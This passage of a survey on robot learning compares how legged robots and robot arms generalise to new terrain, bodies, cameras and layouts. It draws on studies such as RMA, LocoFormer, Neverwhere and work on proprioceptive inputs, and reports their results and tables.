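The researchers trained the second network on different terrains. Some controllers trained on just one of the four test obstacles for 20,000 iterations. Others trained for 110,000 iterations on all four obstacles, on a standard mix of hills, ridges, blocks and stairs, or on all of these together. On every obstacle, the controller trained only on that obstacle did best. The four-obstacle controller did worse than these specialists even though it had spent more iterations on each obstacle, about 27,500.

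The specialists also behaved differently. On gentle slopes, every controller went faster as the slope got steeper. The slope specialist started to brake at about 10 degrees, and the controllers with varied training at about 20. The blind controller kept speeding up until about 27 degrees and failed on steeper slopes. On the steepest slopes, the specialist jumped down instead of braking. At gaps, the controllers with varied training did no better than the blind one. They took short steps near the edge and apparently never learned to step across.

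Each specialist faced the obstacle it had trained on, so this does not show that narrow training is better for a new place. The controller trained on the standard mix had met none of the four obstacles, yet it still did better than the blind one on slopes and drop-offs. After months of everyday walking, babies slow down before a steep slope even if they have never met one, whereas Cassie hardly changed its speed before an obstacle. This may be because Cassie's reward penalised any departure from a fixed speed.

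Whitman and Choset had found a similar drop in performance in 2022. They trained policies for three robot bodies and two terrains, either separately or together, and recorded how far the robots travelled in about 17 seconds of simulation. On 2-centimetre steps, joint training made almost no difference (7.0 metres, compared with 7.2 for separate training). On 10-centimetre steps, it reduced the distance from 6.4 metres to 4.9. Most of this loss came from sharing a policy between bodies. Robots travelled 6.2 metres when the policy was trained for one body on both terrains, but 5.1 metres when it was trained for all three bodies on one terrain.

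Crowley and colleagues suggest two explanations: variety may hinder learning, or the controllers may have needed longer training or larger networks. Whitman and Choset favour the second, and add larger batches of data to the list. A short calculation helps to separate the possibilities. Let Jᵢ(π) be the expected reward of policy π on terrain i, with n terrains that occur equally often. Then

max_π (1/n) Σ Jᵢ(π) ≤ (1/n) Σ max_π Jᵢ(π)

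The left side is the best score for a single policy, and the right side is the average score of n perfect specialists. The two are equal if the robot's observations always reveal the terrain, because a single policy could then do whatever the specialist for that terrain would do. If the observations leave the terrain uncertain, the single policy may have to compromise.

Blind Cassie's high steps are this kind of compromise. Adding a one-bit sensor nearly removed the compromise, which a larger network would not have done. The sighted Cassie had exact heights for the ground in front of it, so its poorer results on gaps and slopes probably came from the network or the training.

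An experiment by Mai, Xu and colleagues (*ParkourFormer*, 2026) supports this view. They trained a simulated humanoid on nine terrains with several kinds of network, including a transformer, which picks out the relevant parts of a history of readings. The table gives average success rates.

| Policy | Nine training terrains | Unseen terrain |
|---|---|---|
| One simple network for all terrains | 46.7% | 21.4% |
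| A separate simple network for each terrain | 88.4% | 58.6% |
| One transformer for all terrains | 90.5% | 84.2% |
| One transformer that also predicts the body's next movements | 94.0% | 93.1% |

Joint training made the simple network perform much worse. The average obscures a split like the one in the infant study: this network succeeded in 94 per cent of runs on rough ground, but in less than 5 per cent going up stairs and less than 1 per cent at gaps. With a transformer, one policy for all terrains did slightly better than the separate networks, and much better on unseen terrain. The transformer and the simple network differ in design as well as size, so a bigger simple network might not have matched the transformer. But the result shows that one policy can be trained on all these terrains without the loss in performance.

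The order of training can also reduce the loss in performance. In *Parkour in the wild*, Rudin, He and colleagues (2025) first trained nine specialists for ANYmal, each on a different terrain and with a map of ground heights. They then trained a single policy to copy all nine using depth cameras. This policy performed worse than the specialists and did poorly on unfamiliar terrain. Finally, they trained it further by reinforcement learning on the nine terrains and 15 scans of real rubble. It improved on the original terrains and learned to cross harder ones for which they could not train specialists directly. The real robot crossed piles of rubble it had never encountered.

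In the last stage, the robot also learned by trial and error to move its body so that obstacles stayed in view of its cameras, which it had not learned from copying the specialists.

### Why a new scene is harder for a colour camera

All the sighted robots described so far used maps or images of distance. Colour cameras are cheaper than lidar, but policies that use them have more trouble in new places. For *The Neverwhere Visual Parkour Benchmark Suite*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) built more than 60 simulated scenes from photographs of two university campuses. They used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs and can produce realistic images from new viewpoints. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross hurdles, gaps, ramps and stairs in these scenes, and was scored on the percentage of waypoints it reached.

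Student policies with a colour camera learned from a teacher policy that had exact information about the terrain. A policy trained on all four tasks scored about 85 per cent in its training scenes and lost about 30 per cent in new ones. In separate experiments, the drop from training scenes to new ones averaged about 50 per cent for stairs but about 10 per cent for jumping across gaps. The researchers had randomly blurred, cropped, rotated and recoloured the training images, but this did not replace the need for a wider range of scenes. Policies trained in a single scene did well there but poorly elsewhere, though slightly better in scenes that looked similar.

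Changes in a scene's colours, textures or lighting alter colour images but not joint angles or ideal depth images. A policy that uses colour images therefore has to learn to ignore such changes. With only about ten training scenes per task, it can instead learn a shortcut, such as lifting the robot's legs whenever a particular brick wall is in view.

The Neverwhere results do not prove that depth transfers better than colour. In the one task where Chen and colleagues compared the two, the depth policies did worse even in the training scenes. Another test fits the explanation better. When the researchers placed highly visible cones at the waypoints, the colour policies improved in both training and new scenes. The cones looked the same everywhere, so a rule based on them still worked in a new scene, but real staircases have no such markers.

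Scores in the simulated scenes can also overstate real performance. Chen and colleagues ran an existing colour-camera policy in four real places and in exact simulated copies of them. It scored 75 per cent on hurdles in both, but on stairs it scored 85 per cent in simulation and 60 per cent in reality.

Surface appearance can also affect real depth sensors. Snow has so little texture that ANYmal's stereo cameras sometimes produced an empty map, and a reflective metal floor showed up as a trench. In *DPL* (2025), a humanoid stumbled in 8 of 10 real trials, mainly because its depth images arrived later and with more distortion than in simulation. Further training with realistic delays reduced this to 4 of 10. By contrast, the humanoid in *Generate, Track, Improve* went from indoor to outdoor terrain without any adjustment to its depth images.

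Ignoring appearance can also cause errors. ANYmal misjudged the foam block because a map of heights contains no information about material. A colour camera might have shown the difference between foam and wood, but the policy would have needed training on enough surfaces to learn what each one looks like.

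## Robots that adjust during use

ANYmal's map of ground heights could not show that a foam block was soft, but the robot detected this when its foot sank. Cameras also can't directly measure friction, load or damage, but these change how a robot moves in response to motor commands. A robot that can work out such conditions from its own movements can adapt to them, instead of using one cautious gait everywhere as blind Cassie did.

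### Estimating conditions from half a second of movement

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed a method called Rapid Motor Adaptation for the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot without a camera. It works as follows:

1. In simulation, 17 numbers describe the conditions of a run. They cover the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network μ compresses these numbers, e, into a code of eight numbers, z = μ(e).
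2. The policy chooses its next action from its body readings x, its previous action and the code: aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ). Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the code comes to represent how the robot should change its movements.
3. A second network, the estimator, learns to predict the code from the last 50 readings and actions, which cover half a second. Training reduces the squared difference ‖ẑ − z‖² between the predicted code ẑ and the true one. The simulated robot walks with the predicted code during this stage, so the training data includes the stumbles that wrong predictions cause.
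4. On the real robot, the estimator replaces the encoder. It updates the code 10 times a second, while the policy acts 100 times a second.

The estimator can work because joints rarely move exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the conditions. For example, a heavy load may make a leg lag behind its target.

In simulated tests with conditions slightly beyond the training range, the robot succeeded in 73.5 per cent of runs, close to the 76.2 per cent of a policy that received the true code. With the estimator switched off, success fell to 52.1 per cent. This was worse than the 62.4 per cent reached by a policy trained by domain randomisation without the code. The six-legged robot that failed when researchers gave it a false map had a similar problem.

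Kumar and colleagues also tried predicting all 17 numbers instead of the code, and the success rate was only 56.5 per cent. They point out that different combinations of conditions can have the same effect on the readings. For instance, a weak motor and a heavy load might both slow a leg. The policy does not need to distinguish between them if the right response is the same.

The real A1 walked over a foam mattress in every trial and managed a 15-centimetre step down in 80 per cent of trials, although its training included no soft ground or stairs. It could carry up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, after training with loads of up to 6 kilograms. Without the estimator, it rarely fell when carrying more than 8 kilograms, but it did not move forward. Each indoor task had only five trials.

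With plastic on its feet, the robot also crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 per cent of runs. In the run the researchers analysed, the code changed after the first slip and did not change back when the robot recovered its rhythm, because the floor was still slippery. The method reacts only after something has happened, which is its main weakness. Sudden drops on stairs, or rocks that blocked several legs at once, sometimes made the robot fall, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that a truly reliable robot would also need vision.

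Newer versions of the method deal with damage to the robot itself. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained an estimator to infer the range of each joint and the weight of the trunk from 0.4 seconds of movement. They tested it on a real 15.7-kilogram robot by restricting the joints of one front leg or putting battery packs on its back. Without the estimator, the policy controlled the robot as if it were undamaged and unloaded. The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded.

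| Change to the robot | Without estimator | With estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Leg joints limited to 30% of their range | 2 | 8 |
| Leg joints limited to 10% of their range | 0 | 3 |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 | 7 |
| 5 kg load | 0 | 5 |

The robot learned to use the restricted leg as a crutch. But it failed in half of the trials with the 5-kilogram load, even though it had trained with loads of up to 7 kilograms. Training a robot on a condition therefore does not guarantee that it will handle that condition on real hardware.

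Li and colleagues' estimator predicted physical quantities directly, an approach that had worked badly for Kumar and colleagues. The task may have been easier for Li's estimator because it had to distinguish only two kinds of change. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) used a similar history of body readings to help a 68-kilogram robot walk when a motor loses power. The robot's policy can also change how often it steps.

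### A robot hand that adapted without an estimator

A policy with memory can learn to adapt even if nobody trains it to estimate anything. OpenAI demonstrated this in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), using a hand that turned the cube's faces. The training program widened the range of simulated conditions as the policy improved, including the cube's size and weight and the strength of gravity.

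The researchers measured adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. When they erased the policy's memory partway through, the hand slowed down and then sped up again. The hand also slowed down when they changed the physics but left the memory intact. It was more likely to fail after this change than after losing its memory, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old conditions.

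The researchers also disabled a random joint after the tenth flip. The failure rate jumped and then fell, but never quite as low as for hands that had started with a disabled joint. The researchers suggest that the policy's memory may have stayed partly set for the earlier conditions, or that the policy needed more time with the disabled joint.

To find out what the memory contained, the researchers trained a separate network to guess from it whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its guesses were close to chance at the start of a run and more than 80 per cent accurate within seconds. Accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50 to 60 per cent, perhaps because mass matters less for turning the faces.

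The researchers compared policies trained with different amounts of variety on a simpler task, turning a solid block. After 4.8 seconds of handling the block, guesses about its size were 68 per cent accurate for the policy trained with the least variety and 83 per cent accurate for the one trained with the most. More varied training therefore made the policy retain more information about its conditions.

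Variety also helped on the real hand. Two policies trained on the block for the same length of time, one with ranges chosen by engineers and the other with ranges that widened automatically. In simulation, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successful turns out of 50, and the one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5. On the real hand, over ten trials each, the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 turns and the other averaged 2.7. With a Rubik's cube that had built-in sensors for its face angles, the best policy completed a full 43-step sequence in two of ten trials. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the sequence.

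### Longer memories and unfamiliar bodies

A robot may need only half a second to detect a slip, but it needs longer to discover how to walk with an unfamiliar body. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy receives no description of its body, but its memory covers up to 18 seconds and continues after a fall. In training, each robot had a random amount of time for practice attempts before a final one. The policy learned to raise the total reward over all the attempts, so information from an early fall could help it earn more reward later.

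The researchers tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten existing robots that it had never trained on, with a score of 1 for reaching the goal. It averaged 0.96 at first and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. Another policy, which received an exact description of the robot's body but remembered only about 1.3 seconds, averaged 0.78. The gap between this policy and LocoFormer was largest on a two-legged robot without ankles, where it scored 0.07 and LocoFormer scored 0.87, or 0.96 after practice.

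A long training history was not enough without a suitable network. Liu and colleagues trained an older type of memory network in the same way as LocoFormer, and it averaged only 0.37.

Researchers also tested LocoFormer on real robots. With one knee locked, a four-legged robot tipped forward at first but was walking on its other three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. After the researchers cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot for 7 to 8 seconds before it began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. A two-legged robot with no ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third.

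None of these injuries occurred in training, but the paper describes only individual demonstrations and gives no success rates. A robot that learns by falling must also be sturdy enough to withstand the falls. Training took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for a single robot, and the researchers had to design the range of bodies by hand.

Robot arms may need to remember for minutes, because a long task can include stages that look alike. But more history does not always help. In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models on a two-armed robot that assembled a toy car. A model that used only the present observation scored 57 per cent, while a version that also received one earlier moment scored 39.5 per cent. The team suggests that the added history introduced accidental patterns. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026)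 describes a shortcut of this kind, in which a policy copies its own recent actions. To counter this, its training method randomly varies which part of the history the policy receives.

RoboTTT stores its history in a small network inside the policy. After each observation, it changes this network's weights W slightly:

W ← W − η∇‖f_W(k) − v‖²

Here k and v are two summaries of the present moment, η sets the size of the change, and ∇ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. The small network f_W learns to produce v from k, and the policy can retrieve this information later. The rest of the policy stays fixed during use, and W returns to its starting value at the start of each run.

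Training on longer histories raised the average score on three assembly tasks from 43.9 per cent, with about half a minute of history, to 71.5 per cent, with more than four minutes. Given a video of a person assembling an unfamiliar circuit, RoboTTT built the circuit in 6 of 10 trials, while a model with another type of memory never succeeded. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) tests robot arms on a task closer to LocoFormer's. The arm has six tries at pushing an object with a hidden property to a target and has to improve from one try to the next.

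### Dream-1 and robots absent from training

A robot can also need less adaptation in the first place. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (October 2026) introduced Dream-1, which the company says can control robots it has never seen, with no data from them. Dream-1 is a *world action model*, which predicts future video as well as the robot's actions.

Lü Qian (2026), in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that Dream-1 outputs the position of each gripper and whether it should open or close, not commands for individual joints. Other software has to work out the joint angles for each robot. This design relies on invariance more than adaptation, because the gripper often needs to be in the same place whether the arm is long or short.

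The same design limits what Dream-1 can do. It does not plan the path of the whole arm, so it can fail near obstacles, when a joint reaches its limit or when an arm moves very differently from those in training. It is mainly for two-armed robots with simple two-fingered grippers, and does not cover walking, dexterous hands or whole-body control. In the company's own evaluation, its average task score was 59 per cent. Lü adds that a benchmark score is not a success rate in real homes or factories.

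Dream Labs presents clips of 27 simulated robots and several real ones, including an 18-year-old research robot called the PR2. It selected up to five runs for each simulated robot, so these clips show what Dream-1 can do but not how reliably it does it. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reported in November that general-purpose language models, rather than specialised models like Dream-1, held the first two places in its index of robot capabilities.

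### Learning on site

If a policy cannot adapt from memory alone, engineers can train it further in the place where it will operate. People often help by taking over when the robot makes a mistake, as in DAgger. Jiang and colleagues collected 100 runs of the toy-car task with such corrections. At an average of 2 minutes each, these runs add up to a little over 3 hours of robot time, on top of 8 hours of earlier demonstrations.

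The standard method trains the policy to imitate only the corrections. It raised scores by 9 per cent on average across four models, and by 13 per cent for the two with long memories. Jiang and colleagues then tried a new method on those two models. The policy still imitated only the corrections, but it kept the robot's mistakes in memory, so it could learn which correction belongs to which mistake. With the same data, this raised scores by 33 per cent. Afterwards, when the robot missed a screw, it could raise its arm, line it up again and retry without help.

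Another half-hour of data prepared the robots for interference. When a person removed the car's roof or a tyre during assembly, RoboTTT put it back in 33 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 for the best model with little or no memory. Both experiments used the same task and robot set-up, so they measure how fast a policy learns to recover, not how well it works in a new building.

Adapting a model to a new robot can also take little data. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduced DreamZero, an earlier model from the team behind Dream-1. After further training on 30 minutes of data from a new robot, DreamZero could do tasks that the data did not include. According to Dream Labs, this used to take hundreds or thousands of hours of data from the new robot.

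Some companies have reduced the data needed to teach a robot a task to a single demonstration. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can learn a task from seconds of demonstration, after more than eight months of continuous pretraining. According to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, the model can either keep the demonstration in its memory and leave its weights unchanged, or update the weights in 1 to 10 steps, where earlier methods could need tens of thousands. IoT Tech News reports Generalist AI's warning that skills held only in memory are more brittle than those learned by changing the weights.

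Language models can store what they learn in practice as text. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each model controls a simulated humanoid for five practice runs per task and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, so notes that only record where things stood in the practice rooms are of little use.

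### Building in known regularities

Engineers already know some relationships that will hold in almost any new place. In *Building Generalization Into Behavior Generation Via Adaptive Compositions of Regularities*, Battaje, Bernhard and colleagues (2026) built a controller from such relationships, which they call regularities. Their simulated robot moves on a flat surface and must stay a set distance from a target. It measures its own velocity, the target's direction and apparent size, and how fast these change. It has no distance sensor but can work out the distance by moving.

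If the robot moves sideways past the target at speed v without turning, the direction to a target at distance d changes at a rate of v/d radians per second. At 1 metre per second, a rate of 0.5 means that the target is 2 metres away, and a rate of 0.1 means 10 metres. Another regularity links forward movement to how quickly the target grows in view. The controller combines these into an estimate d̂ with variance σ², and chooses movements that reduce the expected squared error,

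E[(d − d*)²] = (d̂ − d*)² + σ²

where d* is the desired distance. The robot can lower the first term by approaching or backing away and the second by making movements that reveal the distance. It therefore explores when it is uncertain, although nobody programmed a separate exploration stage.

Battaje and colleagues designed the controller for stationary targets, but it also followed moving ones without changes. When they removed the regularity for sideways movement, the robot moved forwards and backwards to judge the distance instead. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on stationary targets did worse when the target moved, but one with memory eventually matched the controller.

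The researchers then changed the robot's sensors and wheels. With a narrower field of view, the robot moved to keep the target visible. With two driven wheels that prevented it from moving sideways, it turned until the target was to one side, drove forward and turned back. The controller produced suitable behaviour in 16 of 17 scenarios. However, the researchers updated the controller's equations for each change, so the robot did not have to discover the changes for itself.

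The only failure occurred when the robot controlled its acceleration and had no measurement of its velocity. Adding up accelerations gives the change in speed since the start, but not the starting speed. Without knowing its speed, the robot cannot determine the target's distance. A target 2 metres away, seen while the robot moves at 1 metre per second, looks the same as a target twice as large and 4 metres away, seen while the robot moves at 2 metres per second. Battaje and colleagues conclude that the controller lacked information that it could not recover by combining its regularities in any way.

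A robot could in principle work out the distance to a target by accelerating by a known amount, if it carried out the acceleration accurately and measured the result precisely. If its sideways speed increases by 1 metre per second, the direction to a target 2 metres away changes 0.5 radians per second faster, but the direction to a target 4 metres away changes only 0.25 radians per second faster. At a constant speed, though, the two cases give identical readings, so no controller could distinguish them.

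Every form of adaptation depends on a signal of this kind. The A1 cannot respond to oil until its foot slips, and the memory of OpenAI's robot hand held almost no information about the cube's size until the hand moved the cube. Sometimes the robot must make the right movement before its sensors can supply the signal.

### Variety, speed and failure

The methods differ in what engineers have to prepare and in how soon they help.

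| Method | What must vary in training | Time to adjust | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating conditions from recent movement | The conditions to estimate, such as load and friction | About half a second | The robot falls before the estimate changes |
| Long memory | Bodies or tasks, in runs long enough to learn from | Seconds to minutes | The policy copies old actions or relies on outdated information |
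| Further learning on site | The original training can be narrower, if new data covers what is missing | Minutes to hours, or seconds for some recent models | Practice is slow or risky, or never produces the skill needed |
| Built-in regularities | Nothing, because engineers supply the equations | As soon as readings arrive | An equation or a measurement is missing |

Fast adaptation matters most when conditions keep changing. In their simulated tests, Kumar and colleagues changed the conditions about once a second on average. One method they tested adjusted the code using 40,000 steps of experience in the test conditions, or nearly seven minutes of walking. It succeeded in only 41.7 per cent of runs, fewer than Rapid Motor Adaptation with its estimator switched off, because it adapted too slowly. Seven minutes of practice could still be worthwhile for a lasting change, such as a new gripper,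 as long as the robot can practise without breaking anything.

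## Robot arms: the effect of cameras, position sensing and touch

The adaptable robots in the previous section used readings of their own bodies to work out what had changed. On a robot arm, such readings can instead tie the robot to the layout it practised with. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* that an arm coped far better with higher and lower tables when its policy did not receive the position of the arm's hand.

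### The pen and the table

Zhao and colleagues trained π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, on 300 demonstrations of a robot arm picking up a pen and putting it in a holder. In the demonstrations, the table was always 80 centimetres high and the holder stood in the same place. Every version of the policy had an overhead camera and at least one wrist camera. The results table shows how many of 30 trials succeeded at each height.

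| What the policy received | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and hand position | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Images and hand position, with the height reading corrected for the new table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Images and hand position, with random errors of up to 5 cm in the height reading during training | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Images only, with an ordinary wrist camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

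All five versions looked equally good at the training height. The failures at the new heights must have come from the height reading, because correcting it restored every success without any change to the cameras.

The policy had learned a shortcut because the table never changed in training. The hand was always at about the same height when the gripper had to close on the pen. A policy can learn to close the gripper at that height whatever the camera shows, just as the robot in the corridor learned to stop at 6 metres. Over a table 72 centimetres high, it would close 8 centimetres too high.

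Removing the hand position input fixed this better than varying the training did. Zhao and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations at each centimetre of table height from 75 to 84, again 300 in total, and kept the hand position as an input. This policy succeeded in only 7 of 60 trials at 72 and 90 centimetres, both outside its training range. The policy with two wide-angle cameras and no hand position input succeeded in 59 of 60, although it had trained at only one height.

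The researchers repeated the comparison on other tasks, including folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator. On average, removing the hand position raised success from 0 to 85 per cent at new table heights, and from 6 to 64 per cent after sideways shifts, mostly of 5 to 15 centimetres. Removing it made almost no difference in familiar layouts. Policies without the hand position were also easier to move to another robot. After 5,000 steps of further training on a new robot, the shirt-folding policy without it succeeded in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 33 per cent for the policy with it.

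A table that never changes is an extreme case, but the hand's position can reveal where an object is even if the object moves between demonstrations. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, points out that demonstrators steer towards the object, so the hand is soon on its way there. Malili trained simulated arms on noisy readings of an object's position and measured how strongly they responded to a change in the reading. The response, as a fraction of a noise-free policy's, was

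α = V / (V + s²)

where s is the typical error of the reading and √V is the typical error of a guess from the arm's other inputs, mainly the hand's position. When the arm had to fit a nut onto a peg, s was 12 millimetres and √V about 6.5, so α ≈ 42/(42 + 144) ≈ 0.23. If the reading moved by 10 millimetres, the policy's estimate of the nut's position moved by only 2.3.

This is a sensible way to combine two clues during training, but in use the policy steers the hand, so the hand's position reflects the policy's own earlier estimates instead of a demonstrator's knowledge. Policies with a lower α also tended to succeed less often, although the amount of noise in their training data predicted their success rate equally well.

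### Images and actions that stay the same

Hsu and colleagues had made the general argument for limiting what an arm senses in 2022. Let T be a change that raises the table, the objects and the hand by 10 centimetres. If the wrist camera sees only things that moved together, its image does not change:

h(T(x)) = h(x)

A policy that uses only this image chooses the same action at both heights, even if it trained at only one. A fixed camera's image does change between the two heights, and the hand's height reading rises by 10 centimetres. A policy that receives either input has to learn from examples that the difference is irrelevant, and demonstrations at a single height don't include any.

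The same action must also work at both table heights. Zhao and colleagues therefore had the policy output relative hand movements, such as "5 centimetres down", instead of target positions. A target of 82 centimetres above the floor is correct for only one table, so a policy that outputs targets can learn the height shortcut even without a height reading.

Relative changes in joint angles do not work either, because their effect depends on the arm's posture. In an arm with one joint and a rigid link 1 metre long, turning the joint upwards by 0.1 radians raises the hand by 10 centimetres if the link is horizontal, but by less than 5 centimetres if the link already points 60 degrees upwards.

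Zhao and colleagues compared four kinds of action on the pen task, all without the hand position as an input. All four succeeded in every trial in the familiar layout. The version using relative hand movements succeeded in 98 per cent of trials at new heights and 58 per cent after sideways shifts. The versions using absolute hand positions, absolute joint angles or relative joint angles had a success rate of 0 per cent in both tests.

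### Wrist cameras and fixed cameras

Hsu and colleagues compared a wrist camera with a fixed camera on a real arm that had to lift a sponge out of a bin. They trained one policy for each camera on the same 360 demonstrations, and both policies succeeded in 85 per cent of trials under familiar conditions. The researchers then changed one condition at a time and ran 20 trials for each change.

| What changed | Wrist camera | Fixed camera |
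|---|---|---|
| Table height, by 2.5 or 5 cm | 70% | 26% |
| Other objects nearby | 52% | 23% |
| Pattern of the table surface | 28% | 8% |
| Average of all ten tests | 52% | 20% |

The wrist camera helped most when the table height changed, which hardly alters the camera's image. It helped less with a new table surface, which fills much of the camera's view.

A wrist camera is not enough if something the robot needs is outside its view. In one simulated task, the goal was to the left or right of the gripper, where the wrist camera could not capture it, and the gripper could not move up to widen the view. The robot therefore had no information about which way to move. In a similar task without this restriction, some policies learned to move the hand back for a wider view, but they learned slowly.

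For such tasks the robot needs the fixed camera too, which brings back the problem of irrelevant detail. Hsu and colleagues dealt with this by limiting how much information passes from the fixed camera to the rest of the network. An encoder turns the camera image o into a list of numbers z, with some randomness. The training objective is then

task loss + β × D( p(z | o) ‖ p(z) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and p(z) is a fixed distribution that does not depend on the image. If the encoder ignores the image, D can be 0. To tell the rest of the network reliably whether the goal is on the left or the right, the encoder has to accept an average penalty of at least β ln 2, or about 0.69β. This is worth paying, because the arm cannot succeed without the information. Passing on the exact shade of the table as well would raise the penalty without improving the arm's performance.

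Hsu and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks with objects in new positions. Average success was 70 per cent with the wrist camera alone, 56 per cent with the fixed camera alone and 67 per cent with both. When both cameras were used, limiting the fixed one raised success to 84 per cent, but limiting both lowered it to 52 per cent. However, the researchers chose β using a sample of the new positions, which engineers could not do for a place nobody has seen.

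Zhao and colleagues found an even stronger effect of the fixed overhead camera. With two wide-angle wrist cameras, removing the overhead camera raised the success rate from 58 to 100 per cent after sideways shifts. When they moved the pen holder by 20 centimetres, the success rate was 80 per cent without the overhead camera and 0 per cent with it. The overhead camera was unnecessary because the wrist cameras captured everything the task required. With the overhead camera alone, the arm succeeded in 22 per cent of trials at new heights.

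### Wide-angle lenses and varied scenes

A wrist camera with a wider lens sees more of the task, but also more of the surroundings. In *Rethinking Camera Choice*, Xue, Min and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary wrist cameras with fisheye cameras, whose field of view can exceed 180 degrees. None of the policies they tested received the hand's position as input.

The fisheye camera was better on average, and it gained more from a detailed background. On three real tasks, replacing a plain background with a detailed one raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.39 with the fisheye camera and by 0.18 with the ordinary one. Fixed details in the background act as landmarks from which the policy can estimate the hand's position.

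To check this, Xue and colleagues trained the image-processing part of each policy to predict the hand's position. In a cup-lifting task, the average error was 12.3 centimetres with an ordinary camera and a plain background, and 2.4 centimetres with a fisheye camera and a detailed background. A policy without a position reading may therefore still be able to learn a position shortcut from its images. This could help explain why Zhao and colleagues' policies sometimes needed more training after the robot and table were moved to a place with a different background.

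Fisheye policies were more likely to overfit when they trained in simple scenes, but they improved faster as Xue and colleagues added scenes while keeping the total amount of data the same. After training in eight real scenes, the fisheye policy for lifting a cup scored more than 95 per cent in new scenes. The improvement was slower in simulation, where the backgrounds were less detailed and the image encoder had not been pretrained on other images.

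Training in varied scenes does not prepare a policy for a different lens. These policies judged distance partly from how large an object looked, and a new lens changes that size. For example, if a lens makes everything look 20 per cent smaller, an object 20 centimetres away looks 25 centimetres away, and the hand reaches 5 centimetres too far. Xue and colleagues reduced this problem in simulation by randomly scaling the training images by factors from 0.7 to 1.3. The policy then had to compare the object's size with that of the gripper, which is scaled by the same factor.

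### When the hand's position helps

Other experiments suggest that data on the hand's position can help if training keeps the policy from relying on it too much. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) first added this data in the usual way, by joining it to the image data inside the network. This lowered average success on eight simulated tasks from 73 to 63 per cent, even when object positions were like those in training.

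One experiment tested when adding position data to camera images did harm. A camera-only policy carried out an assembly task, but for ten steps its actions were replaced with those of a policy that used both inputs. This made little difference while the hand was moving steadily in one direction, but caused failures when the hand had to change its movement to locate a part. At such moments the image changes only slightly, while the position data is simple and easy to learn from, so the policy with both inputs had learned too little from the image.

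Their remedy changes the training and leaves both inputs in place:

1. An algorithm divides each demonstration into stretches of steady movement.
2. A small network estimates the probability ρ that each moment is a transition between two stretches.
3. During training, the part of the policy that processes the hand's position learns at a rate multiplied by 1 − ρ, so it learns least at the moments when the robot most needs to look.

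Lu and colleagues then tested the policies with objects in positions outside the training range.

| Task | Camera only | Hand position simply added | Hand position with adjusted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly (simulated) | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| Picking from a bin (simulated) | 59% | 32% | 67% |
| Stacking (simulated) | 63% | 49% | 72% |
| Threading (simulated) | 32% | 28% | 49% |
| Moving a cube (real) | 60% | 35% | 75% |
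| Handing over an object (real) | 60% | 45% | 75% |

The two studies agree that simply adding the hand's position can make a policy worse in new layouts. They disagree about whether removing it is the best answer, perhaps partly because they tested different changes. The hand's height still shows how far the hand is above the table when an object moves across it, but becomes misleading when the table moves. Lu and colleagues' training method might not protect against that, since it slows learning from the hand's position only at transitions.

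The range of training conditions matters too. In Hsu and colleagues' sponge experiment, both policies received the hand's position, yet the one with the wrist camera still succeeded in 50 per cent of trials when the table was 5 centimetres lower and 65 per cent when it was 5 centimetres higher. Zhao and colleagues tested larger changes, of 8 and 10 centimetres. Hsu and colleagues also started the hand from random positions, which may have made the hand's position a less reliable shortcut.

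Engineers have good reason to leave the hand's position out of the policy's inputs when they expect tables of different heights and their cameras show the whole task. The case for including it is stronger in precise tasks such as threading, or when the arm blocks the camera's view, as long as training ensures that the policy also learns to use the images.

### Training with one sensor missing

Policies can also rely on the easiest input when it is something other than the hand's position. *DIPOLE* (Tang, Geng and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) studied policies that receive colour images and point clouds, which are sets of 3D points calculated from depth camera data. Like other depth data, point clouds are less sensitive to lighting than colour images, but they often miss small details.

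When a policy is trained with both inputs, one may reduce the training error faster than the other. Once the error is small, further training does little to teach the rest of the network to use the other input, so the policy may not learn to use each input where the other is weak. Tang and colleagues call this *modality collapse*.

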